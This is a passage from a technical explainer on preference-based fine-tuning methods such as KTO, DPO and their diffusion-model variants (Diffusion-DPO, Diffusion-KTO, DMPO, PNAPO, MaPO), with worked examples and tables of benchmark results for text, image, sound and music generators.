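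Even with the reference point, log-ratios are not comparable between prompts the way true rewards would be. If all the recorded answers to a prompt are labelled desirable, KTO pushes up the probability of all of them, at the expense of answers not in the data.

The method needs at least two records in each batch, and a very small batch gives a noisy estimate. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, recommends at least four per step. If the model has already gone through SFT on the same desirable answers, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so developers can fix it at zero to save computation.

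### Setting the weights and beta

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 desirable answers and 10,000 undesirable ones. With equal weights, the undesirable answers would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. If λ_U stays at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. At 10, the starch answer's loss rises from 0.475 to 4.75, and it pushes the model ten times as hard. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, 1 to 4/3, which would put λ_D between 10 and about 13.3.

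The rule comes from experiments in which the best ratio was 4:3 on a mixture of three datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

None of these settings reproduces the loss aversion that Kahneman and Tversky found in people. The default weights are equal, and the rule gives desirable answers at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that these settings work because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable answers more weight.

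They recommend a beta of 0.1 in most cases, a smaller value if the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and up to 0.5 if the reference model is already very good. The learning rate matters more than beta or the weights. KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a model with 8 billion parameters. Hugging Face advises a lower rate, at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when beta is 0.1. If the rate is too high, desirable answers can become less likely along with the undesirable ones.

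### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models from the Pythia and Llama families, with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. The training data combined Anthropic's dialogues, OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences, three public datasets of human feedback. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the answers that would have served as SFT examples.

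After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on the three Llama models, though the difference was statistically significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. On the Pythia models, the methods did not differ significantly.

The best-known result comes from a separate test, in which the team trained an SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. The benchmarks included GSM8K (maths word problems), Big-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and TyDiQA (question answering in several languages).

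| Training | GSM8K | Big-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

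KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K with the same data, but about 5 points lower on TyDiQA. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on Big-Bench Hard. Changing the shape of the curve hurt performance more, and using DPO's curve eliminated nearly all of KTO's advantage on GSM8K.

The labels in these experiments came from splitting preference pairs. The researchers call this method naive because the worse of two answers may still be good. KTO might also have been benefiting from hidden comparisons, since each desirable answer had an undesirable counterpart in the data.

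In one test of KTO, researchers kept only one answer per prompt, so no comparisons remained. KTO still beat DPO on GSM8K, with half as many answers. On OpenAssistant, where the restriction removed 72% of the data, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 63% when trained with KTO and 60% with DPO, a difference within the margin of error. With all the data, KTO's win rate was 65%.

The researchers also discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving as few as one for every ten undesirable answers. With λ_D, the weight on desirable answers, raised to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. These checks show that KTO does not need matched pairs. They are weaker evidence that it works on feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, because the people who respond and the prompts they respond to may be unrepresentative.

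Human judges favoured the KTO-trained Mistral model over the DPO-trained one more clearly than GPT-4 did. Hired workers compared each model's answers to 214 OpenAssistant prompts with the answers in the dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

### How much does prospect theory explain?

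KTO belongs to a wider class that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses. These losses score each output by its implicit reward relative to a reference point, using a value function that never decreases and has diminishing sensitivity to gains. DPO also qualifies if the reference point is the dispreferred answer's implicit reward. In the bread example, DPO treats the starch answer as a gain of 0.5, the margin between the two answers.

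The KTO paper also counts PPO's loss as a human-aware loss, but the fit is less exact. The value function in the paper's proof is exponential up to the clipping limit, so it gets steeper above the reference point instead of flattening out.

To test whether belonging to the class matters, the KTO paper compared DPO and a simplified version of PPO with two methods outside it. DPO and the simplified PPO did at least as well as the other two at every model size, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The simplified PPO trained on existing answers, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every dispreferred one. It matched DPO on all the models except the largest, which suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough and led to KTO. But the comparison is weak evidence about the class as a whole, because it covers only four methods and they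 differ in many other ways.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that preferences don't fully capture how people value answers. Adding 2 to the reward of every answer to the bread question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, but it raises the value of every answer if the reference point stays the same. They suggest that this may help explain why human judges favoured KTO more strongly than GPT-4 did. The argument depends on a fixed reference point, because if that also rose by 2, none of the values would change.

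Other explanations of KTO's success do not involve psychology. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) prove that training a classifier to separate desirable from undesirable outputs also lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe many preference losses as ways of estimating how much the distributions of good and bad outputs differ.

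In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tried adding the weighting function that KTO had left out. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, KTO or GRPO, freshly sampled answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as existing answers from other models. They then limited how much each token's probability ratio could vary and regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. With both changes, training on the existing answers did as well as training on fresh ones.

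Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which would be reasonable to try even without a theory of how people perceive probability. The researchers also accept that a theory developed for money may not apply to generated text. The 2024 paper says that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

### Extreme examples lose influence

In KTO, how strongly an example pushes the model is proportional to the slope of the curve, σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), where z is the difference between the log-ratio and the reference point. The slope is greatest when z is zero and falls towards zero in both directions, whereas DPO's weight falls only when the pair is already in the right order.

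| βz in KTO, or margin in DPO | Weight of a desirable example in KTO | Weight of a pair in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The top rows show examples that the policy gets badly wrong, according to their labels. DPO gives these examples nearly full weight, while KTO gives them almost none. KTO's low weighting helps when the label itself is wrong. If someone clicks thumbs-up on the drying answer by mistake, and the other examples have already made answers like it much less likely, the mistaken label has little influence under KTO.

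The drawback is that KTO cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones that are hard to learn. It may neglect unusual but accurate examples and underfit, missing real patterns in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering beta and training for longer if this happens.

The protection also takes time to appear. All examples start with the same weight, and when beta is 0.1, a log-ratio has to be 20 away from the reference point before the weight falls to 0.105. In the worked example, the two weights were still 0.249 and 0.240. Even so, the Zephyr results suggest that the shape of the curve matters. The version of KTO with DPO's curve, which keeps a high weight on examples the policy gets badly wrong, lost most of KTO's advantage on GSM8K.

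### When the majority prefers an unlikely answer

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, when people contradict each other in the data, DPO's best policy can favour the minority's preferred answer, while KTO's updates move towards the majority's choice as long as the two weights are equal.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.6, and beta is 1. The ratio of the two probabilities under DPO's best policy is

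$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = 1.5 \times \frac{0.2}{0.6} = 0.5$$

So B is still twice as likely as A after training, down from three times as likely before, even though most people prefer A. DPO has learned the preference correctly, since A's implicit reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, but this isn't enough to offset the higher probability the reference model gave B.

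The KL-penalised objective that DPO shares with RLHF prescribes this result, so it would be misleading to call it an error in DPO. Haldar and colleagues restate the formula for the objective's best policy. With beta at 1, which makes the KL penalty strong, a reward 0.41 higher than B's multiplies A's probability relative to B's by 1.5. RLHF with a perfect reward model would therefore also make B twice as likely as A.

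In this example, weakening the penalty makes A the more likely answer once beta is below about 0.37. At the common setting of 0.1, A is about 19 times as likely as B. For B, the minority's answer, to win at that setting, the reference model would have to make it at least 58 times as likely as A. That is a difference of only about 4 in log-probability, and the log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by that much.

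The theorem compares the end point of DPO with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also moves towards A at first, as the fall from 3 to 2 shows, but it stops when the implicit rewards match the 60% preference. KTO's updates always push towards A, although the push weakens as the log-ratios move away from the reference point. The proof for KTO assumes that A and B are the only possible answers, so their reference probabilities in this example would have to be 0.25 and 0.75. The DPO result depends only on the ratio between those probabilities.

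KTO therefore tends to favour the majority's preference, even when the majority is small. A 51% majority pushes the model in the same direction as a 60% majority, but only a tenth as strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this way of settling disagreements conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that it could make models less useful to people with unusual preferences.

### Choosing between KTO and DPO

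Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for single good-or-bad labels, especially when one label is much more common than the other. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better when the judgements contain little noise and few circular preferences, because KTO may underfit. When the judgements are noisy or contradict each other, they expect KTO's resistance to extreme examples to matter more than the risk of underfitting.

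KTO's developers think most public datasets are noisy enough to favour it, because the datasets combine the opinions of many people. The evidence from other researchers is less clear. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, which also contains human judgements, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did.

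## How are DPO and KTO applied to image generators?

DPO and KTO both need the log-probability of an output, which a language model can compute exactly. Many image generators are diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step, and nobody can compute the log-probability exactly for these models. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO instead measure how well the model removes noise from the image.

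### How a diffusion model learns to predict noise

During training, the software mixes an image with random noise. The amount of noise depends on a step number t, which runs from 0 (the clean image) to T (almost pure noise). T is often 1,000. The noisy image is

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon$$

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and a_t and b_t set how much of each goes into the mixture. The model receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt c, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the denoising error, the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction:

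$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1.0, a_t is 0.8 and b_t is 0.6. The noisy pixel is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If the model predicts noise of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01.

To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, uses the model to estimate the noise present, removes some of it and repeats. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation.

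A language model can produce a given answer in only one way, by choosing those tokens in that order. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless series of noisier images. Each series, or path, has a probability that is a product over its steps, much like the product over tokens. But the probability of the finished image is the total over all possible paths:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

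There are far too many paths to add up, so DPO's log-ratio is out of reach.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They take four steps to turn DPO's loss into one that software can compute, and *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also outlines these steps.

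1. **Use whole paths.** The KL divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images. A penalty on the first therefore also limits the second. The log-ratio for an image becomes the average log-ratio over the paths that could have produced it.
2. **Train on one step at a time.** The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its steps, so it equals T times the average for a single step. Jensen's inequality then provides an upper bound on the loss. Because DPO's loss curve bends upwards, the loss at an average margin is never more than the average of the losses. For margins of −1 and 1, the average loss is 0.81, while the loss at the average margin of 0 is 0.69. Training lowers the larger quantity, using a random step each time.
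3. **Add noise to the finished image.** The dataset does not record the path that led to an image, and working backwards from the image is impractical. The software adds fresh noise instead, as in ordinary training. This is an approximation, so the result is no longer a strict bound.
4. **Replace probabilities with errors.** Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, and the policy and the reference model use the same spread. The log-ratio for a step therefore depends only on which model's prediction is closer to the target, which comes down to a difference in denoising error.

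For each image, let d be the policy's error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image:

$$d_\theta(x) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

A negative d means that the policy has become better than the reference model at denoising the image. The loss for preferred image x^w and dispreferred image x^l is

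$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(d_\theta(x^w) - d_\theta(x^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The average is over pairs, steps and noise. Training should improve the model's denoising of the preferred image more than that of the dispreferred one. Beta here includes T and a weight for the step, so it is much larger than in language models, typically in the thousands.

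Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a brick wall", and the dispreferred image shows a blue bicycle. Beta is 2,000.

| Image | Reference model's error | Policy's error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle (preferred) | 0.1200 | 0.1198 | −0.0002 |
| Blue bicycle (dispreferred) | 0.1300 | 0.1301 | +0.0001 |

The margin is −2,000 × (−0.0002 − 0.0001) = 0.6, and the loss is 0.44, down from 0.69 before training. The same images would give a different margin with different noise or another step, so each update uses a rough estimate, whereas DPO for text uses exact log-probabilities.

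As in DPO for text, the loss can fall even when the policy gets worse on both outputs, as long as it gets worse faster on the dispreferred one. This can make training unstable.

### Likes and dislikes on single images

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO in a similar way. They built on D3PO, a 2023 method that treats each denoising step as a separate action with its own value. Diffusion-KTO can then apply KTO's value function to a single step:

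$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-KTO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\Big(w\,\big(-\beta\,d_\theta(x) - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The label w is +1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. Q_ref is the reference point, which the software estimates from mismatched pairs, as in KTO for text. Training lowers the denoising error on liked images and raises it on disliked ones, relative to the reference model and Q_ref.

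With beta at 5,000, as in the study, the red bicycle's d of −0.0002 becomes an implicit reward of 1.0. If Q_ref is 0.2, a like gives the image a value of σ(0.8), or 0.69. The blue bicycle has an implicit reward of −0.5, so a dislike gives it a value of σ(0.7), or 0.67.

Li and colleagues also tried log σ, the curve in DPO's loss, and a curve that put the most weight on images the model already handled well. KTO's S-shaped curve gave the best results, as it had in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests on text.

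The software drew 80% of each batch from the liked images instead of weighting the two labels. This gave likes four times the influence of dislikes, well above the maximum ratio of 3 to 2 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for text.

### What the automatic scores measure

Human judgements of images are expensive, so most studies rely on other models to score them.

| Metric | What it measures | Trained on human preferences? |
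|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How much people are likely to prefer an image for a given prompt | Yes, choices from the Pick-a-Pic dataset |
| HPSv2 | The same | Yes, about 798,000 choices |
| ImageReward | The same | Yes, 137,000 comparisons |
| LAION aesthetic score | How attractive people would find the image, whatever the prompt | It predicts human ratings, not choices between images |
| CLIP score | How closely the image matches the text of the prompt | No, CLIP learned from images and their captions |

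The first three metrics are reward models, so training can raise their scores without improving the images as much. This is a particular concern for PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices that users of a public website made between two generated images. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO usually train on the same data, so a higher PickScore may partly show that the model has learned those users' tastes.

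### The original experiments

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a leading open model of 2023, on about 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. According to Lamba and colleagues, the tuned model produced more appealing images than SDXL and followed prompts better. It also improved on a larger version of SDXL with an extra refinement model. A variant trained on AI-generated feedback did about as well as the one trained on human choices. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the approach as the basis for other open models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.

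The Diffusion-KTO study used an older and smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. To turn Pick-a-Pic's pairs into labels for single images, it counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, and as disliked otherwise. This gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Counting an image as liked only if it had won every comparison worked less well.

The human evaluation used 100 prompts in four styles and 300 judgements from paid online workers. The workers preferred Diffusion-KTO's image to the original model's 75% of the time, to an SFT model's 72% and to Diffusion-DPO's 69%. If each comparison received 100 judgements, the margin of error on the last figure is about 9 percentage points, so Diffusion-KTO has a clear advantage over Diffusion-DPO, though of uncertain size.

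The automatic scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts also favoured Diffusion-KTO over Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO's image had the higher PickScore for 62% of prompts and the higher aesthetic score for 74%, but the CLIP scores were almost even at 53%. Its win rates on HPSv2 and ImageReward were 78% and 52%, though the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which metric. On PartiPrompts, a separate set of test prompts, its PickScore win rate fell to 53%.

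In these tests the team used the published Diffusion-DPO model. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with both methods themselves, and Diffusion-KTO had the higher PickScore for 61% to 71% of prompts, depending on the prompt set. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five automatic scores and three prompt sets. Diffusion-KTO had the higher average in all 15 combinations, though some differences were tiny.

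These results do not show that likes are more informative than comparisons, because the labels came from comparisons and plain imitation may account for much of the gain. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, trained their own SFT version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same dataset. Its average PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts was 0.2124, compared with 0.2120 for Diffusion-KTO, 0.2106 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.2066 for the original model.

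A likely reason is that models stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5, including an early version of SDXL, produced the images in Pick-a-Pic. Copying those images improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 even if it learns nothing from the rejected ones. Diffusion-KTO is closer to copying than Diffusion-DPO is, because 80% of the images in each batch are liked ones. On SDXL, where the dataset's images are no better than the model's own, SFT helped much less than Diffusion-DPO did.

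### DMPO: settling on one preferred style

The same 2025 paper argues that Diffusion-DPO makes images too much of a compromise. Its proposed replacement is divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO).

The argument concerns the direction of the KL divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose 60% of the ideal policy's bicycle pictures are photographs and 40% are watercolours, but the model can produce only one style or a blend of the two. Diffusion-DPO in effect minimises the forward divergence, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something the ideal policy produces. The blend does best by this measure because it covers both styles. DMPO minimises the reverse divergence, which is large when the model produces something the ideal policy would not. Photographs alone then do better than the blend, which the ideal policy would not produce.

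Diffusion-DPO and DMPO have the same ideal solution, so the difference between them matters only because a real model cannot reach it exactly. In a small simulation with two preferred clusters of points, Diffusion-DPO spread its samples over a wide area, while DMPO's gathered around the larger cluster. DMPO's narrower focus could also mean less variety, which would not show up in scores for individual images.

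Let p be σ(margin), the chance that Diffusion-DPO's formula gives the preferred image of winning the comparison. DMPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[p\,\ln\frac{p}{1-\alpha} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right]$$

α is a small number such as 0.01. The loss is zero when p equals 1 − α, a margin of about 4.6 for α = 0.01, and rises again beyond that point. DMPO therefore has a finite target margin, like IPO, while Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. This difference may explain part of DMPO's advantage, separately from the argument about blends.

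The researchers trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and reported these average scores on its test prompts:

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.2203 | 0.2661 | 0.3609 | 5.99 | 0.511 |
| SFT | 0.2224 | 0.2675 | 0.3624 | 5.92 | 0.583 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2256 | 0.2709 | 0.3722 | 5.99 | 0.758 |
| DMPO | 0.2264 | 0.2730 | 0.3741 | 5.94 | 0.856 |

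Diffusion-DPO had already achieved most of DMPO's improvement over SDXL. In image-by-image comparisons on three sets of prompts, DMPO had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO only 51% to 56% of the time. It had a higher HPSv2 score 62% to 72% of the time, but a higher aesthetic score only 43% to 46% of the time.

The gap was much larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DMPO had the higher PickScore for 69% to 74% of prompts. The human evaluation also used this model. Annotators made about 1,500 judgements on images for 100 prompts and favoured DMPO over all the alternatives overall, on visual appeal and on prompt-following. Since the automatic scores show a much smaller advantage on SDXL, the human result may not carry over to stronger models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a more recent model, DMPO had the higher PickScore for 54.5% of Pick-a-Pic prompts.

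### Newer models that follow straight paths

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two families of image generators from 2024, use rectified flow. During training, the software places the noisy image on a straight line between the clean image and the noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here t runs from 0 to 1 and x₁ is pure noise. The model predicts the velocity, x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the image to the noise. Generation follows the predicted direction backwards.

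Diffusion-DPO does not apply directly to rectified flow, which normally generates images without any randomness after the starting noise, so there are no step probabilities to compare. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this process with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every point in time. Each step is again a normal distribution, and the resulting loss is the same as Diffusion-DPO's, except that it uses errors in the predicted velocity instead of the predicted noise.

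They also object to how Diffusion-DPO weights its examples. As in DPO for text, a pair loses influence once its margin is large. With beta in the thousands, even a tiny change in error makes the margin large, and they argue that training then stops refining details too early. Beta also multiplies the size of every update, so existing methods need learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸.

Linear-DPO removes this multiplication and replaces the S-shaped weight with a straight line that never falls below a small minimum. It also slowly updates the reference model to follow the policy. Between margins of −2 and 2, the line differs from the original curve by only about 0.03, so the other changes probably matter more than the line's shape. The paper reports consistent gains over SFT and earlier versions of Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

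### Storing the starting noise

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, criticise the third step of Diffusion-DPO's derivation, which adds fresh noise to a finished image. The model generated that image from a particular noise sample, so adding different noise trains the model on a path it did not follow when generating the image. The usual datasets cannot solve this because they keep only the images, without the original noise.

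Prior noise-aware preference optimisation (PNAPO) stores each image with its starting noise. Rectified flow's paths are nearly straight, so PNAPO can estimate any intermediate stage by drawing a straight line between the noise and the image. The loss otherwise has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's.

To build PNAPO's training data, the model generated two images for each of 20,000 user-written prompts. HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, scored the images in place of a human judge, and the higher-scoring image in each pair was treated as the preferred one. PNAPO also adjusts beta according to the gap between the two scores, and halves beta over the course of training so that the reference model constrains the policy less.

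On FLUX.1-dev, the results for 3,200 test prompts were:

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 | 34.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 | 34.64 |
| Diffusion-DPO with stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 | 1.201 | 34.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO with adjusted beta | 23.00 | 30.96 | 1.197 | 34.68 |
| PNAPO (both changes) | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 | 34.71 |

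Diffusion-DPO barely improved FLUX's PickScore. Storing the noise helped, but combining the two changes gained more than making them separately. Since the team used HPSv2.1 to choose the training labels, the HPSv2.1 score is weak evidence of improvement. However, when they used PickScore instead, the HPSv2.1 score still rose to 31.49, so the gain does not depend on using the same metric for labelling and evaluation.

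GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects, in the right number, colours and positions, without relying on preferences. FLUX scored 0.65 before training, 0.66 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.69 with PNAPO. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the scores were 0.68, 0.69 and 0.73.

Training FLUX took about 35 processor-hours with PNAPO and 422 with Diffusion-DPO. In a small human evaluation, 10 people each judged 20 pairs of images. They preferred PNAPO's images in 72% of judgements on visual appeal, 56% overall and 52% on matching the text. With 200 judgements, only the result for visual appeal is clearly different from an even split.

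Lu and colleagues compared PNAPO only with methods that train on a fixed dataset. Since 2025, reinforcement learning methods such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO have also worked for these models. These methods generate and score new images throughout training, which takes computation that PNAPO avoids.

### Training without a reference model

Margin-aware preference optimisation (MaPO) drops the reference model. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, argue that the reference model hinders training when the preferred images look very different from what the model normally produces. For example, when a model that mostly makes realistic pictures is being taught to draw cartoons, Diffusion-DPO measures progress against the original realistic model and keeps the policy close to it. Lowering beta weakens this constraint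 but, in their account, often makes the images worse.

MaPO combines ordinary training on the preferred image with a comparison between the two images. If ℓ is the model's denoising error on an image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}} = \ell_w - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\phi(\ell_w) - \phi(\ell_l)\big), \qquad \phi(\ell) = \left(\frac{\ell}{e^{\ell}-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

The function φ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1, with lower errors giving higher scores. Because the scores are bounded, the model cannot keep reducing the loss by increasing the rejected image's error, as it can with Diffusion-DPO.

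To test the argument, the team built datasets for cultural representation, safe images and cartoon style, and had two AI judges rate the results. MaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO was larger when the training images differed more from the reference model's images. It was small for cultural representation and largest for cartoons. MaPO also cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%.

The results for general preferences are less consistent. When Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO both raised its PickScore from 22.4 to 22.9, and MaPO had the higher aesthetic score, 6.34 to 6.03. The DMPO paper tested a published MaPO model based on SDXL and found a PickScore of only 0.2213, much closer to the original model's 0.2203 than to Diffusion-DPO's 0.2256. The two teams may have tested different versions of MaPO. Both found that MaPO's images had a higher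 aesthetic score than Diffusion-DPO's, though that score ignores the prompt.

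## Do they work for sound, video, robots and molecules?

DPO and KTO apply directly to models that produce speech, proteins or robot movements one step at a time, because these models give exact log-probabilities for their outputs, as language models do. Many sound, music and video generators can use the diffusion losses instead.

Researchers have reported gains for sound, video, robots and molecules. Most researchers ranked the outputs with an automatic measurement, although a handwriting study used fewer than 200 human choices per style. In one speech study, researchers assumed which output was better without measuring it, and DPO sometimes made the model worse.

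| Output | What ranked the outputs | How researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound effects | A model that scores how well a sound matches a text | Human ratings and automatic scores |
| Music | Three automatic scores | Listeners' choices and automatic scores |
| Speech | A speech recogniser and a pronunciation check | Automatic checks and a small listening test |
| Robot movements | Task success and automatic cost functions | Trials on real robots and in simulation |
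| Proteins | Laboratory measurements of binding | Laboratory measurements of binding |
| Answers about images | An AI judge, plus damaged images | Automatic tests and experts' choices |
| Handwritten characters | One researcher's choices | Two students' ratings and automatic scores |

### Sound, music and video: another model ranks the outputs

Tango 2 generates short sound clips from descriptions such as "People cheering and race cars racing by". Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024, *Tango 2*) built it by training an existing diffusion model, Tango, with Diffusion-DPO's loss on 15,025 preference pairs. CLAP, a model that scores how well a sound matches a text, picked the better clip in each pair, with no human labelling.

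For about 5,700 of the pairs, Tango generated four clips from the same description, and the one with the highest CLAP score became the preferred clip. For the other 9,300, GPT-4 made the description slightly wrong, for example by replacing the race cars with bicycles or reversing the order of two events. Tango then generated one clip from the original description and one from the altered version. The training data paired both clips with the original description, so they shared a prompt, as DPO requires.

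| Model | Sound quality (people, 1–5) | Match to description (people, 1–5) | CLAP score | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | 3.81 | 3.77 | 0.54 | 2.51 |
| Tango 2 | 3.99 | 4.07 | 0.57 | 2.69 |
| Tango 2 without altered descriptions | not rated | not rated | 0.54 | 2.64 |

Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which measures how much a set of generated clips differs from real recordings, became slightly worse. The altered descriptions seem to account for most of the gain in CLAP score. However, the team also trained the model on the preferred clips for one pass before DPO. The comparison includes no model that had only this step, so it doesn't show how much DPO itself contributed.

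The human ratings covered 50 descriptions, with at least four people rating each clip. The human rating for match rose by 0.61 for descriptions of a single event and 0.27 for descriptions of several events, while the CLAP score rose by only 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. The sample is small, but the CLAP score evidently doesn't reflect part of what people hear.

For music, *MR-FlowDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined three automatic scores: CLAP for how well the music matched the text, a predictor of production quality, and a measure of musical consistency. Its models generated 16 pieces for each of 20,000 descriptions. A pair entered the training data only if one piece beat the other on all three scores, with a particularly large lead on at least one. This produced 90,000 pairs.

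The consistency score was also high for silence and noise, so the team had to set an upper limit on it.

Listeners compared pieces for 100 descriptions, with five judgements per pair. The table gives net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with 95% intervals. The small model has 400 million parameters and the large one a billion. MusicGen is an earlier open model.

| Listeners' judgement | Small model against its original | Large model against its original | Small model against MusicGen |
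|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 25.0 ± 12.0 | 16.7 ± 10.0 | 2.2 ± 11.7 |
| Sound quality | 12.5 ± 12.4 | 43.3 ± 10.5 | 17.1 ± 10.3 |
| Match to text | 24.1 ± 11.6 | 1.9 ± 9.3 | −2.9 ± 10.2 |
| Musicality | 20.4 ± 12.3 | 17.0 ± 10.3 | 2.7 ± 11.3 |

Both models improved overall, but the large one did not clearly match the text better than before, and the small one beat MusicGen only on sound quality. FAD became much worse, rising from 2.70 to 6.47 for the small model on a public test set.

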